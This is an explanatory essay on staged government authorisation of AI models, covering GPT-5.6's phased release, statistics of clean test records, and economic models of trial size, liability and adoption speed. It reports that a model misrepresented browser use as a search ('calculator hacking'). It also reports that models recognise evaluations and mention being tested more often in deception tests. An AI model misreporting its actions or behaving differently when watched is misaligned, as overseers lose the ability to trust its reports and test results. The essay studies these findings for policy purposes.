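# Staged and conditional government authorisation of AI systems

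## What is staged authorisation, and what can only be learned after release?

Under staged authorisation, a government permits a product in successive steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. The release of OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.6 roughly followed this pattern. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had given to the US government, which had asked for the limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026), there were about 20 partners, and a testing centre in the Commerce Department did further work on the model before officials cleared a wide release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

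Governments authorise a product in stages when they cannot tell in advance whether it is safe. Officials may learn more from a month of use by a few people than from another month of tests, and any problems occur on a small scale.

Under the older arrangement, nobody may sell a product until a regulator approves it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether AI could have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides on new medicines. They define "approval regulation" by two powers. The regulator makes the firm run tests, and it uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. These powers reinforce each other, since a firm has good reason to test carefully when the results could lead to a veto. A new drug goes through Phase I trials for basic toxicity in healthy people, then Phase II and III trials for safety and effect in patients, before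 the agency decides whether it can be sold.

Drug trials already proceed in steps, but the steps ordinarily come before any pharmacy stocks the drug. An interim approval lets a product reach customers while the main decision is still open. It is limited in time, users or uses, and the government can withdraw it. While it is in force, the firm must produce confirmatory evidence, which is the evidence needed for full approval. Conversion is the decision to turn an interim approval into a full one. Revocation is the withdrawal of either kind of approval.

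Suppose a regulator lets a firm's payment software, which moves money without a human clerk, serve 5,000 customers of one bank for a year. The firm has to report every mistaken transfer and show by the tenth month that the software makes mistakes less often than the clerks did. If the firm shows this, the regulator converts the conditional approval into a full one, and any bank may buy the software. If the software does worse than the clerks, the regulator revokes the approval. The right decision is less clear when the evidence is late or ambiguous.

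### What staged authorisation is not

Companies often choose to release products in phases. In April 2026, The Information reported, Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with selected partners but not the public. This is a capped release, which limits the number of users partly to learn about harms. Economists also call it beta testing. It can look like an interim approval from the outside, but the company picks the users, decides what counts as a good result, and can skip a stage if a competitor is catching up. Under staged authorisation, the government decides whether the release can move to the next stage.

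Voluntary testing before release informs officials but gives them no power to block a model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the US government early access to new models before an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to do so, while Meta declined. A firm that dislikes the testers' findings can, in principle, release its model anyway. Under one-off licensing, the regulator can refuse a release, but it decides only once, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to learn more about the model afterwards.

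Under liability alone, a firm can sell its product without permission, and people harmed by it can go to court. This works tolerably where the harm is visible and it is obvious who caused it, but with AI often neither is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, points out that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A court also cannot recover more than the firm owns, which matters if the harm is very large.

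GPT-5.6 only partly resembles these. The process looked like an interim approval, but the company took part voluntarily, and the White House officially denies that it amounts to an approval, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’* noted. A closer legal parallel is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that lets firms test products on real users under relaxed or special rules.

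### Why tests before release miss some harms

Staged authorisation is worthwhile only if use in the world reveals things that earlier tests do not. Drug regulators have an advantage because they mostly know which dangers to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, a common danger with medicines, for which researchers have standard measurements and usable probabilities. Nobody has a comparable list of dangers for a general-purpose AI model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) similarly contrasts medical devices, which the regulator judges in narrow settings, with general models, which may turn out to have abilities that nobody thought to check. The institute still wanted such models to be approved before sale, with more monitoring afterwards.

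Researchers can now partly measure how far tests diverge from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared the frequency of misbehaviour in those replies with its frequency after the newer model's release. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, covers only those misbehaviours in which the model produces forbidden content. On these, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, which is close to chance. A decision before release would ordinarily rest on the usual kind of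 test.

Even the better method badly underestimated one misbehaviour, which the team calls calculator hacking, where the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributed most of its large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for engineers, but a regulator learns only after release which details of the environment mattered.

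Tests can also fail to reproduce real conditions because a model can often tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge. But in tests built to catch deceptive or rule-breaking conduct, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release.

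Some harms are too rare to turn up in testing before release. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million will probably miss. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

Users also change their behaviour after a product is released. They find new purposes for it, connect it to other tools and bring it problems that did not exist when the tests were written. When the OpenAI team repeated its forecasts with public chat records from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Other differences between the two sets of records may explain part of that gap, but the age of the public records is the most likely cause. Hostile users adapt the most. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early plan for handling AI incidents, listed unexpected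 misuse among the risks that may exist only outside a test. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave much the same reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way in which people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

AI systems can cause problems in combination even when everybody means well. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most assessments look at one model in isolation, and few involve representative numbers of human participants. Ten thousand copies of a trading program might each behave sensibly in a test and still all sell in the same minute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a fault in one model can spread to all the applications it powers.

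Some harms take time to appear. A junior accountant who lets a program check her work may lose the ability to check it herself, but not in the first month. The executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a framework in which companies may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026), and no 30-day test can show what happens in month six. The product may also change by then. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, partly because the company kept adjusting the model's standing instructions.

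### How much a clean record proves

When tests or the first months of limited use turn up no harm, a statistical rule called the rule of three gives a rough idea of how reassuring that should be.

Let *p* be the chance that any single use causes harm, and let *n* uses go by without any. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance of a perfectly clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the harm rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

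(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, the probability of seeing at least one harm would have been above 95%.

After 3,000 clean uses, the harm rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. After 2.5 million, it could be as high as about 1.2 in a million. These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate may be zero. But they matter for a widely used product. At 10 million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 harmful results daily, and 3,000 clean tests would not rule that out.

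A capped release is statistically useful because it can produce far more observations than testing before release. Twenty testers who run 150 tasks each produce 3,000 observations, while 50,000 customers who use the product 50 times each produce 2.5 million, under real conditions.

The 3,000 clean uses suggest a harm rate below about 0.1% only if the uses are independent. Suppose that harm depends on how an organisation has set up its computers, so that every use goes wrong where the set-up is vulnerable and none does elsewhere. Then 3,000 clean uses at 20 organisations amount to only 20 observations, which are consistent with about 14% of all organisations being vulnerable. Even that figure assumes that the 20 organisations are typical, and partners chosen for their trustworthiness are not.

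A further complication is that tests of AI systems seldom come back clean. They turn up failures, the developer fixes them, and what everyone wants to know is how likely the next use is to produce a failure of a new kind. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, treat this as a version of an old problem in ecology: after cataloguing the animals in a forest, how likely is the next one to belong to an unseen species? Their method gives an upper limit on that chance, and the developer can check it after every test and stop whenever it is low enough. (The simple rule of three assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests beforehand.)

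They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a second AI had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. Because there were so many kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of producing a new one. The same number of sessions without any failures would have lowered that limit to 0.1%.

Li and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the test cases come from the same mix of uses that the product will have after release, or the tester knows how the two mixes differ. If the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one use to the next, they call the problem hopeless, because past results then carry no information about future ones.

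An attacker can make a rare failure common. Suppose only one request in 10 million triggers a flaw by accident. Someone who finds the right wording can trigger it almost every time, and can post the wording online for others to copy. That increase could not have been predicted from any amount of innocent use, so developers search for such flaws deliberately. Before it previewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It still keeps a rapid-response process for the ones it did not find.

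Counting uses also ignores how bad a harm is. An event with odds of 1 in 100 million and a cost of $100 billion costs $1,000 per use on average, and it would take about 300 million uses without such an event to rule out odds that high. Li and colleagues show that if the possible harm has no upper limit, sampling cannot establish an upper limit on its expected cost. A limited release is therefore good at exposing harms that are fairly common and fairly small. For rare disasters, regulators need other grounds for confidence, such as understanding how the product works or deliberately searching for the worst case.

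### The two errors

A regulator with evidence of this quality will sometimes approve a harmful product or block a good one. People injured by a harmful product can often complain, but those whom a blocked product would have helped usually never find out, so a regulator that listens to complaints will lean towards refusal. Firms do complain about delays. OpenAI objected that the preview kept its best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems against attack. That is a real loss to the public. OpenAI also risked losing customers to rivals during the wait, but that loss is mostly private, since those customers would still have had an AI model to use.

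Staging reduces the harm from both errors. A harmful product might reach 5,000 people before revocation instead of 50 million, and a good one reaches at least some of its users early. But the regulator can still make both errors when it decides on conversion. Suppose the interim period covers 3,000 uses and a product's true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, which the regulator would consider unacceptable. There is about a 74% chance that no harm occurs during the period, in which case the regulator would convert the authorisation. If the true rate is instead 1 in 100,000, which the regulator would accept, there is still about a 3% chance of a harm during the period, and a regulator that revokes at the first harm would then revoke a good product. A stricter or looser rule makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Making both less likely requires more uses, which exposes more people before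 the regulator knows whether the product is acceptable.

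## How much is the information from an interim approval worth?

Whether it is worth exposing people to an unproven product depends on the value of information, which is how much better a regulator can expect its decision to be if it learns something first. Information has value only if it could change the decision. If officials would approve a product whatever a trial showed, the trial has no value for that decision.

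### A worked example

Suppose an AI system is worth +100 per period to society if it is safe and −400 if it is unsafe, and the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe. (The units could be millions of dollars.) Releasing it to everyone is worth, on average,

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50

per period. A regulator that must decide once and for all refuses and gets 0, even though the system is more likely than not to be good.

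Now let the regulator decide twice. In the first period it admits 5% of the eventual users. If gains and harms both shrink in proportion, this costs 5% of 50, or 2.5. Suppose the trial has an 80% chance of revealing whether the system is safe. The regulator expands the release if it learns that the system is safe, and otherwise stops. The second period is then worth

0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56

and the whole plan is worth 56 − 2.5 = 53.5, against 0 for refusal.

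Even a full release in the first period would be worth 6 (−50 + 56) if the regulator could reliably end it afterwards. Keeping the trial small adds the other 47.5.

The result also depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks the system is. Refusal is always worth 0, and the alternatives over two periods are:

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release to everyone in both periods | 5% trial, then decide |
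|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 64 |
| 30% | −100 | 53.5 |
| 50% | −300 | 32.5 |
| 80% | −600 | 1 |

When the chance that the system is unsafe is 10%, the cap does more harm than good, because it keeps a probably safe system from 95% of its users for a whole period. The regulator would do better to release the system to everyone and watch it, which is worth 132 if the chance of learning is still 80%. The trial's advantage over the best one-off decision is largest at 20%, where full release breaks even and the regulator is least sure what to do. The trial remains worthwhile until the chance of an unsafe system reaches 81%, because it exposes only 5% of users and the example assumes that the harm stops when the trial does.

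The plan is worth more when the trial is more likely to reveal whether the system is safe. With a 30% chance that the system is unsafe, the plan is worth 32.5 if the trial has a 50% chance of revealing the truth and 11.5 if it has a 20% chance. If the trial's chance of revealing the truth is below about 4%, the regulator should refuse approval.

So far the trial has revealed either the truth or nothing, but real trials can mislead. In the earlier example, a product that causes harm once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of getting through a trial of 3,000 uses without incident. If unsafe systems are like this product and safe ones always have a clean record, then out of 100 systems, the 70 safe ones pass, and so do about 22 of the 30 unsafe ones. About 24% of the systems that pass are therefore unsafe. Since full release loses money when more than 20% are unsafe, the regulator should refuse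 it even after a clean record, and the trial has no value. The trial would have to catch at least 42% of unsafe systems to be of any use here.

An interim approval should be credited only with what officials could not have learned without exposing anyone. If laboratory tests had a 50% chance of settling the question beforehand, the trial would matter only in the other half of cases, and it would add about 27 instead of 53.5. OpenAI's simulated deployments, which replay old conversations with a new model, are an attempt at such a test. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest guess, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. But it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Forecasts are most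 useful for the rates that change, but nobody knows in advance which those will be. The team also estimated that it could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour in live traffic only at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher, so even a full release can leave rarer kinds unnoticed.

### How many people should go first?

The 5% and the 80% in the example are arbitrary, and in reality they are connected, since regulators usually learn more from a larger trial. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out how large the first stage should be. In its model, one developer has already built a system that may harm people who do not use it, for example by making fraud easier. The model has two periods, and in the second the regulator can reverse what it allowed in the first. The developer is sincerely more optimistic about the harm than society is.

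Simplified a little, the model uses these quantities:

- *N* is the number of people who might use the system, and *m* is the number who use it in the first period.
- *k* is the smallest number of first-period users that guarantees learning.
- *a*, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning rises. That chance is (*m*/*k*)ᵃ, up to a maximum of 1.
- *b* is a user's benefit per period, after subtracting any harm that users expect to suffer themselves. The developer has no competitors, so it can charge this much.
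- *h* is the expected harm that one more user causes, added up over everyone affected.
- *G* is the expected gain per person in the second period if the trial succeeds, because the regulator can then release the system if it is beneficial and withdraw it if it is not.
- *w* is the importance of the second period, and 1 − *w* that of the first. A short trial of a product with a long life means a *w* close to 1.

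If *h* is no larger than *b*, the system looks beneficial on average, and the regulator should let everyone use it at once. If *h* is larger than *b*, each first-period user costs society *h* − *b*, and the only reason to admit anyone is to learn. If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator refuses the system and the second period is worth 0. The regulator therefore chooses *m* to maximise

*w* (*m*/*k*)ᵃ *G* *N* − (1 − *w*)(*h* − *b*) *m*

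Dividing by (1 − *w*)(*h* − *b*) turns this into

(*m*/*k*)ᵃ *L* *N* − *m*, where *L* = [*w*/(1 − *w*)] × *G*/(*h* − *b*)

*L* is the information benefit-cost ratio. It compares what a person stands to gain later from an informed decision with what one user costs society now. The best *m* is the point at which one more user adds as much in information as in harm:

(*aLN*/*k*) (*m*/*k*)ᵃ⁻¹ = 1

Solving for *m* gives the cap:

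*m* = *k* [*aLN*/*k*]^(1/(1 − *a*))

or *k* if that is smaller, since there is nothing to learn from users beyond *k*.

Suppose *N* is 100 million, *k* is 10 million and *a* is 0.5. In the first example, *G* is 70 and *h* − *b* is 50, so if the two periods matter equally, *L* is 1.4. The formula then gives more than *k*, so the regulator should admit the full 10 million users. If the system were much more dangerous, worth about −2,570 per period if unsafe, and the other figures stayed the same, a full release would lose 700 per period on average and *L* would fall to 70/700, or 0.1. The cap would then be 10 million × 0.5² = 2.5 million users, with a 50% chance of learning.

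A developer with an *L* of 0.18 would choose 10 million × 0.9² = 8.1 million users, with a 90% chance of learning. A small disagreement about risk is enough to produce that *L*. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have an *L* of about 0.18 if it put the chance of an unsafe system at 20% instead of 30%. Measured in units of the cost of one first-period user, society gains 2.5 million from the smaller trial and only 0.9 million from the larger one, because the extra learning is worth less than the cost of the additional users.

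The formula implies that the regulator should expose fewer people when a harm is harder to detect, because each user reveals less about it. If *k* doubles to 20 million, the best trial shrinks to 1.25 million users, and the chance of learning falls to 25%. If only a full release to 100 million people could guarantee learning, the best trial would have 250,000 users and a 5% chance of learning. With such low chances, the regulator would usually end up refusing.

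Better measurement can lower *k*. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from small tests at Anthropic. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. That probability is often above zero even for requests that a model nearly always refuses. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest requests in the test to the riskiest request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of comparisons, with tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. Such forecasts could make a small trial considerably more informative. But the method assumes that the test and the release involve the same mix of requests, and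 the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals.

The formula always gives at least a tiny trial because it assumes that *a* is below 1, which means that the first few users provide the most information. If the chance of learning instead rose in proportion to the number of users, the best trial would be either the full *k* or nothing, and with an *L* of 0.1 society would gain nothing from either. Proportional learning is more realistic for rare failures, since doubling a small trial roughly doubles the chance of seeing one. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a fixed cost of running trials would also leave some systems neither tested nor released.

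Software companies face a similar problem when they release new features in phases. According to *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021), they use small early steps to limit risk and wait until half of users have the feature to measure its effect, because comparing two equal groups gives the most precise result. With 5% of users in one group and 95% in the other, the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide as with an even split. A small trial may therefore catch a glaring failure but miss a slight worsening in something common, such as the rate of billing errors. The paper also notes that if a feature changes during the release, the whole cycle should, strictly, start again. Evidence from a trial of an AI model can likewise go out of date when the model changes.

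### Why taxes and liability fall short in the model

Economists usually recommend that people who harm others pay for the harm. A developer that paid for all the harm would weigh it as society does and would choose the right trial without needing a regulator's permission. In the model, an unregulated developer suffers at most as much as one household. With 100 million households, that is a tiny share of the total harm, so the developer would almost always release its system to everyone at once.

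Guerreiro and colleagues show that making the developer liable for actual harm solves the problem completely if the developer and society have the same beliefs. A more optimistic developer expects to pay less in damages, so it takes more risk. A developer that is certain its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, so liability does not restrain it before harm occurs.

The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on the harm that the regulator expects. This corrects for the developer's misjudgment of the harm in the first period, but not for its misjudgment of what the trial will show. An optimistic developer overestimates the chance of a good result, so it overvalues the trial and makes it too large. The regulator could adjust the tax to offset this, but only if it knew how optimistic the developer was. It could not rely on developers to tell it, because the adjusted tax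 is lower for pessimists and every developer would claim to be pessimistic. A single tax rate would be right only for a developer of average optimism.

The size of these errors varies a great deal. Putting the dangerous system from above into the formulas, with a developer that puts the chance of an unsafe system at 20%, gives:

| Rule in the first period | Users in the trial | Chance of learning | Share of the possible gain to society |
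|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set by the regulator | 2.5 million | 50% | 100% |
| Tax on expected harm, paid in full | 3.2 million | 57% | 98% |
| Liability for actual harm, paid in full | 8.1 million | 90% | 36% |
| Tax on expected harm, limited to the firm's revenue | 10 million | 100% | 0% |

With these numbers the tax falls only slightly short, so private beliefs alone are a weak reason to prefer a cap to a tax. The problem in the last row is more serious. The expected harm from each first-period user is about eight times what the user pays, so a firm that cannot pay more than it earns would not cover the harm even by handing over all its revenue. Adding users would then cost it nothing, and it would keep adding them until it was certain to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that limited funds cause this failure even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

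A cap avoids these problems because the regulator can set it at *m* using only its own estimates, without knowing what the developer believes. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the best one, so each runs a trial as large as the cap allows. After the trial, the regulator either lets everyone use the system or withdraws it. The regulator has to make this decision itself, because a developer that bears little of the harm would keep selling some systems that the trial had shown to be harmful on balance.

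This depends on the assumption that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. A firm that feared its own product, or did not want to pay for a trial, might admit fewer people than the quota allowed, and a maximum cannot make it admit more. The claim that taxes fail also applies only to taxes charged at a fixed rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that would confiscate a developer's revenue unless it served exactly the right number of people, but such a tax would effectively be a quota.

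The case for a cap is stronger if users overlook harm to themselves, as when people who rely on a language model slowly lose a skill. The developer can then charge full price, rather than the lower price users would pay if they noticed the harm, so it has less reason to hold back and its choices move further from what is best for society.

Guerreiro and colleagues think liability can be a good alternative to caps when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can trace harm to its source. They suggest this view of developers fits the United States, which they describe as relying on lawsuits after the fact, while Europe leans towards bans and supervised testing. But a month after their paper appeared, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the US government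 was beginning to treat the most advanced models as products that need review before a wide release.

### Why the same economists once found approval insufficient

The January 2024 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, first published November 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that testing followed by regulatory approval could not produce the best outcome. Liability could do so if firms were able to pay in full, and if they were not, mandatory testing combined with liability came close. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024) presented this to general readers as a warning against relying on any single measure, including safety tests modelled on clinical trials.

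The difference arises because, in the early version, the developer also decides how novel a system to build. More novel systems are more useful but less predictable, and approval comes too late to influence that choice. Suppose a firm can build a modest system that is certainly safe and worth 50 per period, or an ambitious one worth +200 if safe and −4,000 if unsafe, with a 30% chance of being unsafe. Society would prefer the modest system, which is worth 100 over two periods, to the ambitious one, which is worth 59 under the same 5% trial with an 80% chance of learning whether it is safe. But a firm that collects the benefits and bears none of the harm expects 122 from the ambitious system and 100 from the modest one, so it builds the ambitious one. If it had to pay for the harm, it would build the modest one. Once the ambitious system exists, the regulator allows the trial because the trial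 is worth 59 and refusal is worth 0.

In the early version, everyone also has the same beliefs about the risk, which removes the main objection to liability. Even the smallest test reveals the whole truth, so there is no need to decide how many people should take part.

Guerreiro and colleagues changed these assumptions one or two at a time. In their September 2024 revision, they added disagreement between developers and society but still let the developer choose how novel the system would be. They now recommended testing plus approval as the practical option, though they conceded that developers might still build systems with the wrong degree of novelty. In the March 2025 version, they took the system as already built and made learning depend on the number of users. Under these assumptions, a cap followed by a second decision achieved the best possible outcome.

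The later result does not refute the earlier one, because a cap controls who may use an existing system, while liability influences what firms decide to build. A government concerned about both use and development has reason to adopt both policies, although liability will have less effect if firms are very optimistic or cannot pay.

### What the model takes for granted

The regulator in the model wants only what is best for society, and Guerreiro and colleagues measure what is best by the regulator's own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the cap is wrong too. If the developer with an *L* of 0.18 is right and the regulator still sets a cap of 2.5 million, society gets about 80% of the gain it could have had from the trial. If the regulator is right but the trial is run as the developer wants, society gets 36%, so in this example too much caution is the less harmful mistake. The comparison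 assumes an honest mistake, but officials might choose a small trial because they would take the blame for visible harm, or a large one because they are too close to the industry. Guerreiro and colleagues call the second danger, usually known as regulatory capture, a significant risk, but they leave it out of the model.

The regulator would also have to estimate *L*, *k* and *a*, none of which has an established value for AI. With *a* at 0.5, the best trial size grows with the square of *L*, so a regulator that overestimates *L* by 40% will set a cap about twice as large as it should be. One response is to start with a small cap and revise it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a firm that learns privately, both by expanding and as time passes, and whose interests differ from society's. It argues for a cap on how fast the firm may expand, adjusted as new information arrives.

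The model assumes that the first users are no different from anyone else, whereas real trials of frontier AI models have admitted selected organisations. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the programme under which Anthropic shared Mythos, as the kind of trial they have in mind. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a different main purpose, which was to let defenders of important software find and fix its flaws before attackers had similar tools. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If users like these produce more benefit than harm, the trial is justified even without the information it provides. But the regulator also learns less from it about how the general public would use or misuse the model. The number of people involved may be small too. If each of the 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had 10,000 people using it, the example's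 figures would imply a 14% chance of learning what the regulator needs to know, before allowing for how unrepresentative the companies were.

In the model, everyone sees the results of a successful trial. Glasswing shows that a company may have good reasons not to share them. By late May Anthropic had published only totals and selected examples, because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Checking the findings also took time. Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software, of which human reviewers had assessed 1,752 and confirmed 1,094 as serious. A regulator that had to decide at that point would have relied mostly on the model's own estimates. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reported that the secrecy was worrying regulators, and quoted a call for no organisation to be "contractually restricted from warning others".

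A firm that controls its own trial can also choose which results to show. In the first example, if a trial at one site wrongly clears an unsafe system 10% of the time and the regulator sees the result, the plan is worth about 44 instead of 53.5. If the firm runs trials at five sites and shows only the best result, the chance that an unsafe system passes rises to 41%, and the plan is worth about 14. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which one party runs experiments to persuade another and can choose to disclose extra results later. This option matters only if the party making the decision does not know how many further experiments the other could run. A regulator can therefore partly protect itself by finding out how many trials a firm can run and requiring the results of all of them.

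The model also assumes that the regulator can and will withdraw a system. In the first example, the trial has a 24% chance of revealing that the system is unsafe. If the regulator expanded the release anyway, society would lose 400, so each 10 percentage points of probability that it does so lowers the plan's value by 9.6. If that probability is above 56%, it would be better to refuse at the start. The trial has a further 20% chance of revealing nothing, and if the regulator expands the release in that case too, the plan's value falls by another 10. If the regulator always expanded the release, the plan would be worth −52.5.

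## When is it better to wait than to learn from limited release?

Whether a regulator should hold a system back or run a trial depends mostly on how people find out about harms. If knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the system, a trial exposes people to danger without teaching much. But if harms show up only in use, waiting teaches nothing. Economists have modelled each case, and a more recent model combines them.

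### Harms that become known with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for going slowly. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may also cause a disaster, for example through disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, every industry that uses it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some cannot switch back. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

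Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster lies ahead. If it does, it has the same chance of striking each year, however many industries have switched. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that a disaster lies ahead, and λ the yearly rate at which it would then strike. After *t* quiet years the probability has fallen to

μ(*t*) = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀)

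Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀, the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen, at 20%. They set λ, the yearly rate at which it would arrive, at 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average if one is coming. The probability that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

An industry should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if stuck after a disaster)

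where η is the chance that it cannot switch back. Quiet years lower μ, and the new technology's lead grows, so more and more industries pass this test, starting with those that would do the least damage. In the paper's numerical example, η is 0.5 and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

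Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capability and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefit. In industries where it would be smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since an industry that greatly harms others may bear little of that harm itself. A uniform tax slows adoption in every industry without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that the government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others decide for themselves. This would stage adoption by use, with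 the safest uses first.

The 40 and 60 years come from an example and are not forecasts. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one and pulls ahead slowly, so there is little to lose by waiting in the early years. A system that was already far better would justify quicker adoption. The most important assumption is that people learn as much by waiting as by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede that early use may also teach something, in which case experiments in a few industries could make sense.

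### Harms that become known through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses that assumption. In its model, the regulator chooses what share of users to admit in the first of two periods. If the system is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in time for the second period equals that share, so admitting half the users gives a 50% chance and admitting nobody gives none.

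The system in the earlier example is worth +100 per period if safe and −400 if unsafe, and it has a 30% chance of being unsafe. Admitting everyone in the first period loses 50 on average but reveals whether the system is safe. It can then be withdrawn if unsafe, so the second period is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. The two periods together are worth 20, so full release is better than refusal despite the expected loss in the first period. If the two periods count equally, this holds until the chance that the system is unsafe reaches 33%. Without learning, the limit would be 20%.

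A 5% trial would be useless here because it would have only a 5% chance of exposing an unsafe system, rather than the 80% assumed earlier. Finding no problem would therefore not justify a wider release. As in the earlier case of proportional learning, the regulator should admit everyone or nobody.

Gans also considers a release that nobody can reverse, so that everyone admitted in the first period keeps the system in the second. The regulator can still decide whether to admit anyone else. If the chance that the system is unsafe is 15%, the regulator should admit 71% of users first, although it would admit everyone if it expected to learn nothing. If the chance is 22%, it should admit 44%, although it would otherwise refuse. So irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, while the prospect of learning persuades a mildly pessimistic one to take some risk. Above about 23% it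 should refuse. (The January 2024 version of the paper contains slips in the algebra that would put the limits for the reversible and irreversible cases at 50% and 27%. Its own equations give 33% and 23%.)

Gans calls the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning". Suppose that tests away from the public have an 80% chance of exposing an unsafe system during the first period. The table compares the best first-period choices under each kind of learning.

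| Chance that the system is unsafe | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Admit everyone | Admit everyone | Admit everyone | Admit everyone |
| 15% | Admit everyone | Admit 71% | Admit everyone | Wait for tests |
| 22% | Admit everyone | Admit 44% | Wait for tests | Wait for tests |
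| 30% | Admit everyone | Refuse | Wait for tests | Wait for tests |
| 40% | Refuse | Refuse | Wait for tests | Wait for tests |

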